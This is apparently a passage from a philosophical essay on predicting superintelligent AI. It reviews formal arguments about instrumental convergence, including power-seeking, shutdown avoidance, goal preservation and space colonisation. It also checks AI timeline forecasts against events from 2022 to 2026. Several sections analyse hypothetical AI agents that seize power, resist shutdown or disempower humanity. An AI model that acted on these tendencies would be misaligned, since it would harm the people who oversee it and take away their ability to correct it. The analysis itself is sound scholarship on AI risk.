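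Thorstad adds that the claim that an agent will pursue power is much weaker than the claim that it will cause a catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict that an agent will disempower humanity, we have to know that it wants power enough to accept that result, which the convergence argument alone does not establish.

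Thorstad also criticises a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The theorem concerns an agent that receives a reward in each state of the world it visits. If the same rewards are shuffled among the states, at least as many arrangements favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. Shutdown leaves the agent in one state forever, so they concluded that agents would tend to avoid it.

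Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem favours entering it. A sensible agent would presumably treat all these states as much the same, so the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. Nielsen's standard of equal probabilities had a similar weakness. The objection is strong against arguments that count states, but it does not affect the calculation about building machines, which relies on the machines being useful for the work.

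*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, challenges Bostrom's claim that agents will protect their final goals. It argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to pursue a goal it has. Even if this is right, agents may still protect their goals. An agent that chooses whichever option it expects to lead to the most paperclips will still refuse to become an agent that makes none.

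### What a randomly chosen goal makes more likely

If we know nothing about a superintelligence's goals, we can treat them as drawn at random and ask which choices become more likely. Gallow imagines an agent called Sia and gives each way the world could turn out a random value for how much Sia wants it. Every world has the same average value, values above and below that average are equally likely, and each world's value is independent of the others.

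If Sia has only two options and no later decisions to make, each has a 50% chance of being the better one, even if one is to gather resources and the other is to dance the Macarena. With three or more options, those that leave less to chance are more likely to be the best. The expected value of a gamble is an average over many possible outcomes, so it tends to be moderate, whereas a certain outcome can be very good or very bad. Similarly, one roll of a die is more likely to be a 6 than the average of ten rolls is.

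Gallow measures this effect for normally distributed values. The spread of an option's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. This gives a spread of 1 for a certain outcome and ½ for a gamble between four equally likely outcomes. If Sia can choose between one certain outcome and two such gambles, there is about a 40% chance that she will choose the certain outcome and about a 30% chance for each gamble. In Gallow's own example, the chances are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that each of three options has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, so we can't be confident which one Sia will choose if we don't know her desires.

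The advantages can be larger when Sia has later choices to make. Suppose she will get one of ten prizes, and can either take the one offered today or wait for the others. Today's prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will usually wait. In many simple cases she is also likely to keep her present desires, because keeping them lets her later pick the better of two outcomes, while changing them would commit her to one. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, technology, greater intelligence or resources.

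A bias towards having more choices can put survival at risk. Gallow describes a game in which Sia may stop safely at any time or play another round of Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she gets to choose again, so most of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette. All else being equal, she is therefore more likely to play than to stop. In a later online reply, Gallow admitted that the biases he describes can conflict, since plans with more choices may also leave more to chance, and that he did not know which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

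Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. He defines power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a 50% chance, leaving the other two with 25% each. With more money, it could give its favourite an 80% chance, leaving the others with 10% each. Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly chosen goal will take the money with probability 1 in a case like this, where more power helps whatever the agent wants. The proof assumes only that the agent maximises expected utility and does not value all outcomes equally.

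If the extra power helps with only some goals, the agent is merely more likely than not to choose it. The table applies the two models to small examples. In these examples, all values are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution (normal in the second row), and the agent tosses a coin when its options are equally good.

| Choice | Model | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Two different acts, with no later decisions | Gallow | Chooses each 50% of the time |
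| One certain outcome or two four-way gambles | Gallow | Chooses the certain outcome about 40% of the time |
| Keep its desires, or change them and lose a choice between two outcomes | Gallow | Keeps them about 67% of the time |
| Take the first of ten prizes or wait | Gallow | Waits 90% of the time |
| A free choice of three outcomes, or of only two of them | Tarsney | Chooses the wider range about 67% of the time |
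| A free choice of 100 outcomes, or one of them for certain | Tarsney | Chooses the wider range 99.5% of the time |

In practice, options rarely differ only in how much power they give. Tarsney shows that some cannot be ranked without knowing more about the agent. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and gives the other three equal chances. The other lets it raise any one of them to 50%, leaving about 17% for each of the rest. Choosing either option could reasonably be called seeking power, but an agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the others prefers the first, while an agent that wants one outcome and dislikes the others prefers the second.

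The convergence argument becomes more useful as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Almost every goal makes absolute power attractive, but an agent that is already well off may decline to risk what it has. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 to the agent and the worst is worth 0, and a bid for absolute power succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise leads to the worst outcome. The bid has an expected value of 0.7, so the agent will make it if it expects 0.5 from doing nothing, but not if it expects 0.9.

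Gallow has said that anyone who objects to his argument should object to how he assigns probabilities to desires. I think this is the main weakness of his model for many of the goals people worry about, because those goals give similar values to similar worlds. An agent that wants paperclips will prefer a world with 18 of them to a world with 10. Gallow treats the values of those two worlds as unrelated, so in his model a year spent building machines has no general tendency to help.

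Real AI systems will not get their goals from a random draw. Gallow notes that a system trained for a task is more likely to have that task as a goal than any other particular goal, and Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random.

### The silence of the sky

If almost any superintelligence would colonise space, we might expect to see signs that one has already done so. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no trace of intelligent aliens, and the puzzle now bears his name. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, considers what would follow if life arose easily on suitable planets, of which he put the number in our galaxy at about ten billion. We should then expect to have noticed a colonisation wave, provided that four assumptions hold:

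1. Primitive life has a significant chance of developing into a civilisation like ours.
2. Such a civilisation is likely to learn to build self-copying probes if it prospers for a few hundred more years.
3. A civilisation with such probes has a significant chance of using them to colonise space.
4. We would notice if the wave reached us.

Only the third is the colonisation prediction, so the silence could instead mean that one of the others fails or that life is rare. Humans evolved from apelike ancestors in about two million years, which Bostrom took as a sign that this step was not very improbable. He was less sure about the much longer path from primitive life to apes.

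The strength of the evidence depends on how many superintelligences have arisen near enough, and long enough ago, for us to see their colonies. Suppose we think it equally likely that 90% or only 1% of superintelligences expand visibly and, independently, that ten or none have arisen within view. An empty sky should lower our credence in the 90% hypothesis from 50% to about 34%, and raise our credence that none have arisen from 50% to about 69%. If we were already 90% sure that there were none, our credence in the 90% hypothesis would fall only from 50% to about 48%.

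The faster colonists travel, the weaker an empty sky is as evidence that none are coming, because they arrive sooner after the first light from them. A wave that starts 1,000 light years away and travels at a tenth of the speed of light arrives about 9,000 years after its first light. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the gap is only about 110 years.

Vinge preferred a different explanation. In his interview with Kelly, he said that other civilisations may be so weird that there is no way to interact with them, and that he found this more plausible because he could see humans becoming weird too. In Strange Horizons magazine, he compared the unknown world after the singularity with the mystery of why we hear nothing from other civilisations. Bostrom rejected the explanation in 1998, because he expected even very strange minds to spread through space.

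Strangeness explains the silence only if nearly every superintelligence is too strange to notice. If each of ten superintelligences independently had an 80% chance of being too strange to notice, the chance of missing all ten would be only about 11%. Vinge's explanation therefore requires a confident prediction that hardly any superintelligences will do something as conspicuous as rearranging the stars. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that we cannot know what they will do.

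Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) reports the astronomer Michael Garrett's proposal that advanced AI cuts short the life of technological civilisations. This would explain why we see no biological aliens. But a superintelligence that destroyed its makers and survived could colonise space itself. The proposal explains why we see neither aliens nor their AI only if such systems usually perish with their makers or do not spread into space.

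### When several agents compete

Bostrom's other prediction from 1998, about economic rationality, applies when no single agent is in control. Omohundro illustrates the pressure on competing agents to have consistent preferences with an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If the agent will pay a dollar for each move to a city it prefers, a rival can repeatedly take three dollars from it and return it to where it started. Agents with preferences like these lose resources to their rivals, so the survivors should have fewer such preferences. Bostrom adds that an agent has much less reason to remove every inconsistency if it does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit it.

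Competition makes other predictions less certain. An agent may have no room to expand if its rivals have already claimed everything within reach, and Bostrom acknowledged in 2012 that nobody fully understood how uncertainty about rivals would change an agent's instrumental goals. Competition even weakens the tendency to keep the same final goals. An agent might decide to value keeping its promises for its own sake, and let others verify the change, so that they trust it enough to make a deal.

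Agents that want power may also tolerate others that have it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Tarsney points out that one agent's power does not always reduce another's. If everyone in a group ordering pizza would accept anyone's choice of toppings, each person has complete control over the pizza. This stops being true when people want different things and refuse to defer.

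If we knew that one superintelligence wanted to fill the galaxy with paperclips and another wanted to fill it with park benches, we could not predict from their goals alone whether they would fight or divide the galaxy between them. We would also need to know how strong each was and whether they could make binding agreements.

| Prediction | One dominant agent, goal known | One dominant agent, goal unknown | Several agents |
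|---|---|---|---|
| Broad end state | Good, if the goal is stable and achievable | A list of candidates at best | Depends on strength and bargaining as well as goals |
| Gathering resources | Good for long-term, open-ended goals | Fairly good if the goal is probably of that kind, weak if it is random | Likely, but limited by rivals and agreements |
| Colonisation wave | Good if distant matter would serve the goal | Plausible, with the silent sky as weak evidence against it | Plausible, but not who would lead it or where it would stop |
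| Avoiding exploitable preferences | Little pressure from outside | Little pressure from outside | Good, where rivals can exploit mistakes |
| Exact methods | Poor | Poor | Poor |

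## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, checked against events

All of these predictions assume that a superintelligence exists. Forecasters have spent much longer predicting when one will arrive, and enough of their forecasts have now proved right or wrong to show how intervening variables cause errors.

Vinge predicted when superintelligence would arrive in the same 1993 essay in which he called the world after it unknowable. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superintelligence, but 2030 is still four years away.

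Suppose "surprised" meant a 5% chance that it would come before 2005 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2030, with the other 85% spread evenly over the years between. Someone who kept those figures, and learned nothing in 33 years except that it had not happened yet, would now see about a 57% chance of it coming between 2027 and 2030, because the earlier years have been ruled out.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied a database of 95 dated predictions. Experts contradicted one another considerably, and the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. If people in every decade say "about twenty years", the expected date gets a year later every year. But different people made these predictions, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that an average can move or stay still just because the group of forecasters has changed.

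The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts did no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and both authors agreed with her. The study is still evidence that experts disagreed, but it does not show that their expertise was useless.

### The tournament of 2022

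In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for a tournament about threats to humanity. Over four months they answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another to change their forecasts. They stopped on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Events had settled 38 of the questions by the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

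In one question, each group forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In three other questions, the groups forecast how well language models would score on standard tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

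| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The gold medal carried 5.4 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts. Progress in language models drove all four results, so the forecasters' errors count as fewer than four independent mistakes. Even so, both groups clearly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

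Forecasting errors like these have little to do with smarter minds, because participants in the same tournament were also far too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The forecasts were wrong because investors, engineers and governments did less than expected, not because hydrogen plants are inherently unpredictable.

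Across the settled questions, individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so we cannot use these results to decide whose view of the distant future to trust.

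The underestimates continued after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

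A forecaster can predict test scores correctly and still misjudge what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that someone may expect high scores and still expect human-level AI to come late, because they consider the tests a poor guide to it. A surprising score would then give them no reason to change their forecast date.

### "AI 2027" and its authors' dates

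*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed forecast of this period. In this scenario, AI systems take over programming at a leading company early in 2027, speed up the company's research, and become superintelligent within the year.

The year 2027 was the authors' mode, or most likely single year, but many readers took it as a confident prediction. The authors' medians, the dates by which they gave a 50% chance, were later. The median can fall after the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and spreads the remaining 48% over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is in 2029, and the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the mode is wrong.

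AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by two of its authors, Eli Lifland and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the early figures are reconstructed from other statements.

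| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both men moved their dates later during 2025, partly because progress was slower than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The best score on a test of software repair was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that one American company would lead its rivals by three to nine months, but the actual lead was two months at most.

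*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved both medians back toward the present by about a year and a half, because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It judged the scenario wrong about China, since the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects into a single national effort.

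Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They count AI as reaching this level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the author who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

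### What moved the forecasts in 2026

The November change came mainly from new evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

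Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) By their estimate, AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario in "AI 2027". Less than three months earlier, the probability of a factor that high by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's model.

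When progress speeds up, the expected arrival date moves closer. Work that would have taken four years at the old pace takes less time, and even less if the pace keeps increasing.

| Present pace, relative to the old one | Time needed if the pace stays constant | Time needed if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 37 months | 20 months |
| 2 times | 24 months | 15 months |
| 3 times | 16 months | 11 months |

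METR's range therefore allows anything from 11 to 37 months, even for a forecaster who knows exactly how much work remains. Mowshowitz (2026) says more generally in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in acceleration can dramatically change when things happen. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

American chip rules mostly affect who can build advanced AI. Chinese companies had been using chips they could not import by renting computing power from data centres abroad. In November the US Commerce Department introduced a rule that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese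 AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

The effect of restricting chips depends on what else Chinese developers can do. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes how Chinese companies train their systems on the output of American ones. This method, called distillation, could make up for some of the missing chips, but American developers are trying to stop it too, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Restricting either chips or distillation might have little effect if the other stayed available, so a forecaster who studied the two restrictions separately could badly underestimate their combined effect.

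If American companies stay ahead, the rule may have little direct effect on when the first superintelligence arrives. It could still have an indirect effect, because a company with no close rival has less reason to hurry, and a government that fears no foreign rival may be more willing to slow its own companies down.

Laws could directly affect when advanced AI arrives. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) reported a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed milder legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would let the government block risky training, and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

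A rule requiring such a wait would slow development most when companies are moving fastest. If a new generation of models takes six months to build, a wait of two to three months lengthens the cycle by a third to a half. If AI research assistants had cut the building time to two months, the same wait would at least double the cycle.

Nobody knows whether governments will adopt these proposals. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two AI forecasting systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with technical checks on data centres. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, suspected that the systems were unreliable on a question this unusual, but admitted that it looked bad to reject their answer the first time it conflicted with his views.

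Since August, Lifland and colleagues have avoided the problem by forecasting what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This makes their forecasts easier to interpret but leaves out an important variable, the chance of a slowdown. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 45%. Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology could still give different dates if they disagree about how likely Congress is to slow development.

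The autumn fall in AI shares is another reason to expect slower progress. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a US index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centres after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections.

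Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money for computing power. Data centres take a long time to build, so a fall in investment today would mostly affect the computing power available in later years. The AI Futures Project's February grading gives a rough idea of the size of such an effect. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the passage from full coding automation to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. This delay is comparable to the changes the authors made to their dates in 2025 and 2026.

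### Institutions and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such forecasts give too much weight to what happens in laboratories. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. The speed of adoption depends on how quickly people, organisations and laws change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. On this view, a breakthrough in 2027 might have little effect on most of the economy for many years.

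The record since then partly supports them. Todd notes that, as he and most other forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output. But adoption has exceeded the forecasts by some measures. By the end of 2025, AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks, when most forecasters had expected 4%. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

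The argument that institutions adopt AI slowly is strong for hospitals and courts, but weaker for AI research. An AI company can adopt its own system the day it works, without waiting for a regulator or retraining an industry. If a few companies can use AI to improve AI, superintelligence could arrive before the rest of the economy has adjusted to earlier systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be wrong to infer that other institutions have decades to prepare, even if they are right about how slowly those institutions adopt AI.

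### The latest expectations

By the end of 2026, several prominent forecasters expected major milestones within two or three years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). In November his co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

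| Forecaster | Milestone | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

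These forecasts concern different milestones, so they may conflict less than they seem to. None is strictly a forecast of when superintelligence, as defined here, will arrive, although a superhuman AI researcher might soon produce it.

### Whether the uncertainty shrinks

The errors in this record cannot show that a superintelligence is inherently unpredictable. The arrival date is an intervening variable, and a forecaster could get it wrong by fifty years without learning anything about how a superintelligence will behave. Researchers, investors and officials of ordinary intelligence surprised the forecasters of 2022.

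Lifland drew a similar distinction in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He and his co-authors tried to describe the main events as they considered most likely, but he said the AI's goals were "very hard to predict". They chose specific goals because the story needed some. A reader could check the scenario's dates year by year and still not know whether the goals were right.

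As the date approaches, forecasters will learn which companies are ahead, how much computing power they have and what the law allows. This should reduce only the uncertainty that comes from such intervening variables. If people recorded their credences about the agent's behaviour every year, their uncertainty would fall, then level off when only the part due to chance or the agent's intelligence remained.

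The gap between forecasts has shrunk somewhat. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and four years apart by January 2026, partly because they work together and have persuaded each other. The improvement is also much less impressive relative to the time remaining. During 2020 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time left from about 30 years to 10. During 2026 he and Lifland cut theirs from between five and nine years to perhaps one or two.

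New information should be expected to reduce a forecaster's uncertainty only on average. A forecaster who is 90% sure that a system will arrive next year has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If news of a possible treaty lowers that probability to 50%, the uncertainty rises to 1 bit, although the forecaster knows more than before. Uncertainty that failed to shrink would not be evidence of a superior mind either, since the expected wait for a radioactive atom to decay also stays the same however long one has already waited.

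### When AI systems do the research

The surprise of November 2026 suggests an objection to this division. Forecasters misjudged the pace of progress less than three months ahead, while AI was doing more of the research than ever before. If machines make the discoveries that determine when superintelligence arrives, and people cannot foresee what a smarter researcher will discover, then the arrival date is also inherently unpredictable to some degree.

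The objection has some force for the period after a superhuman AI researcher arrives. A forecaster could know everything about that system's origin and still be unable to say what it would discover, or how soon. Its discoveries would affect how a later superintelligence came about, but they would be hard to predict because the researcher itself is so intelligent. The same uncertainty therefore concerns the road to the later superintelligence and is inherent to the AI researcher.

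It explains much less about the record so far. In August, Anthropic already had some of the information that forecasters lacked. METR's published assessment leaves much of it out, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz argues that outsiders should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration in public. If he is right, attentive people could have predicted the acceleration.

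Individual discoveries may also be harder to predict than the total progress they produce. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of 100 independent advances with the same expected size, and each has a standard deviation equal to that size. The standard deviation of the total is then a tenth of the expected total, because large and small advances tend to offset one another. A forecaster could get the year's progress nearly right without foreseeing any particular advance. If all the progress depended on one such advance, the standard deviation would be as large as the expected progress. The objection is therefore strong only if the arrival date depends on a few discoveries.

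Discoveries by human researchers are hard to foresee too. To show that AI makes research less predictable, one would have to find that forecasters with the same access make larger errors when machines do the research than when people do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to such access, and states that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. They had difficulty measuring how fast the company was already progressing and how much of that speed was due to AI. Managers have similar difficulty working out how much a new employee has contributed to a team.

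## Whether contingencies add up or cancel out over the long term

Forecasters have misjudged how fast AI would improve over just a few years, so forecasting a thousand years ahead may seem hopeless. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* reports that studies consistently find long-range forecasts less accurate than short-range ones. In Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, accuracy fell towards chance at about five years out but stayed better than chance. But Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, so nobody has measured whether the decline continues.

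Bostrom's example of a traveller shows that uncertainty need not grow over time. Suppose that after one hour she is equally likely to be in any of eight places, which leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. If after five hours there is a 99% chance that she has arrived at her destination, only about 0.11 bits remain. Missed trains and traffic jams affect when she arrives but have little effect on where she ends up.

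She is predictable because she has a destination and corrects for delays. Someone who tosses a coin every minute to decide whether to step east or west has no destination and doesn't correct for earlier steps. The standard deviation of that person's position is 10 steps after 100 minutes and 100 steps after 10,000. The same number of accidental events can therefore leave one person's position almost certain and another's very uncertain.

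Some features of the far future do resemble the traveller. The Sun will leave its present stage of life in about five billion years, regardless of near-term political events. Bostrom suggests that the very long-term future may be relatively easy to predict because cosmologists can study it. But cosmology does not help much to predict what people or their machines will be doing.

### The Technological Completion Conjecture

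In his Technological Completion Conjecture, Bostrom also proposes that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops.

Neglect may delay a capability without preventing it. If nobody pays for research on it now, somebody may reach it later by another route, or better instruments and theories may make the neglected route easy enough to need little effort. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance of achieving some capability in any decade. They then have a 40% chance of achieving it within a century and a 99.4% chance within a thousand years. The expected wait is 200 years, with a standard deviation almost as long, so a forecaster could easily be wrong about the date by a century and still be right that the capability would be achieved.

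To work out which capabilities are possible, Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses computer simulations and established physics to study systems that nobody can build yet. No comparable method exists for predicting how people will use a capability, which depends on intervening variables such as laws and individual choices. People may also never use a capability they have.

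The conjecture could be false if a capability were consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult for any amount of work to achieve. It could also be false if researchers never developed the only technology that would provide a capability, even though they were able to and continued other research. If interest in the capability faded, so that the 5% chance halved every decade, the chance that anyone would ever achieve it would be less than 10%.

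The conjecture applies only if research continues, so a complete halt would make it useless without refuting it. It is very hard to test, because a capability still missing in the year 5000 might arrive in 6000. Still, it seems plausible for capabilities that many groups want and can pursue in different ways. If superintelligence is physically possible, the conjecture implies that people will eventually be able to build one, but a forecaster would still not know who will build it or what goals it will have.

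### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument against predicting history, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Its core has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, no such method can predict the course of history.

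Anyone who considers antibiotics or nuclear weapons will probably accept the first step. Popper thought the second was decisive. A person who could state today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already know it, so it would not be tomorrow's discovery. He added that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

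That argument is convincing about the content of a discovery. A teacher can predict what her pupils will find out next week only because she already knows it, and nobody already knows what humanity will discover. As with the Stone Age forecaster and the wheel, the argument is less convincing about broad results. People can expect medicine to improve without being able to name the next drug.

Popper held that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it, and he accepted some social forecasts, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions. The argument is therefore compatible with Bostrom's conjecture. Nobody can say how engineers will achieve a capability, but the capability itself is predictable if every likely series of discoveries eventually leads to it.

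The order of discoveries can still have permanent effects. Suppose that biologists would eventually learn both how to make a pathogen that could kill everyone and how to stop it. Humanity survives if they learn to stop it first, but if they learn to make it first, somebody may release it and kill everyone before there is a defence.

Popper's argument also complicates the division between the two kinds of uncertainty. Discoveries made before a superintelligence exists are intervening variables, because they are part of how it comes about. If Popper is right, their content is unpredictable in principle, not merely hard to predict, so the road to superintelligence can be unpredictable in principle too.

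This does not make the superintelligence inherently unpredictable. Once scientists make a discovery, anyone can remove the uncertainty it caused by adding it to the file. A superintelligence's exact moves might be unpredictable only because we lack the time to calculate them, but adding to its history would not help us predict them. Whether an uncertainty is one of principle is therefore a separate question from whether the file removes it.

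### Tarsney's model of how long a difference lasts

Tarsney asks how far ahead the effects of a present action extend. He is testing longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. An obvious objection to this view is that we can't predict those effects well enough.

In his model, somebody acts now to raise the chance that the world will be in a better state, such as containing an intelligent civilisation. The difference lasts until an outside event nullifies it. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the action saved. Alternatively, if humans had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken their place, so that the world would have contained a civilisation anyway. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none happens within t years is:

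P(the difference survives) = e^(−rt)

| Annual rate r | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.005% | Practically 0 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

A high rate means that our influence fades quickly, but the far future can still be predictable. Suppose events that create a civilisation where there is none have a rate of 0.0009 per year, and events that destroy one have a rate of 0.0001. In the long run there will be a civilisation 90% of the time. Whether humanity survives this century would change that probability by less than 0.005 percentage points 10,000 years from now. Contingencies cancel out in this example, so a forecaster can be fairly confident that a civilisation will exist in the distant future, even though people alive today can barely affect whether it does.

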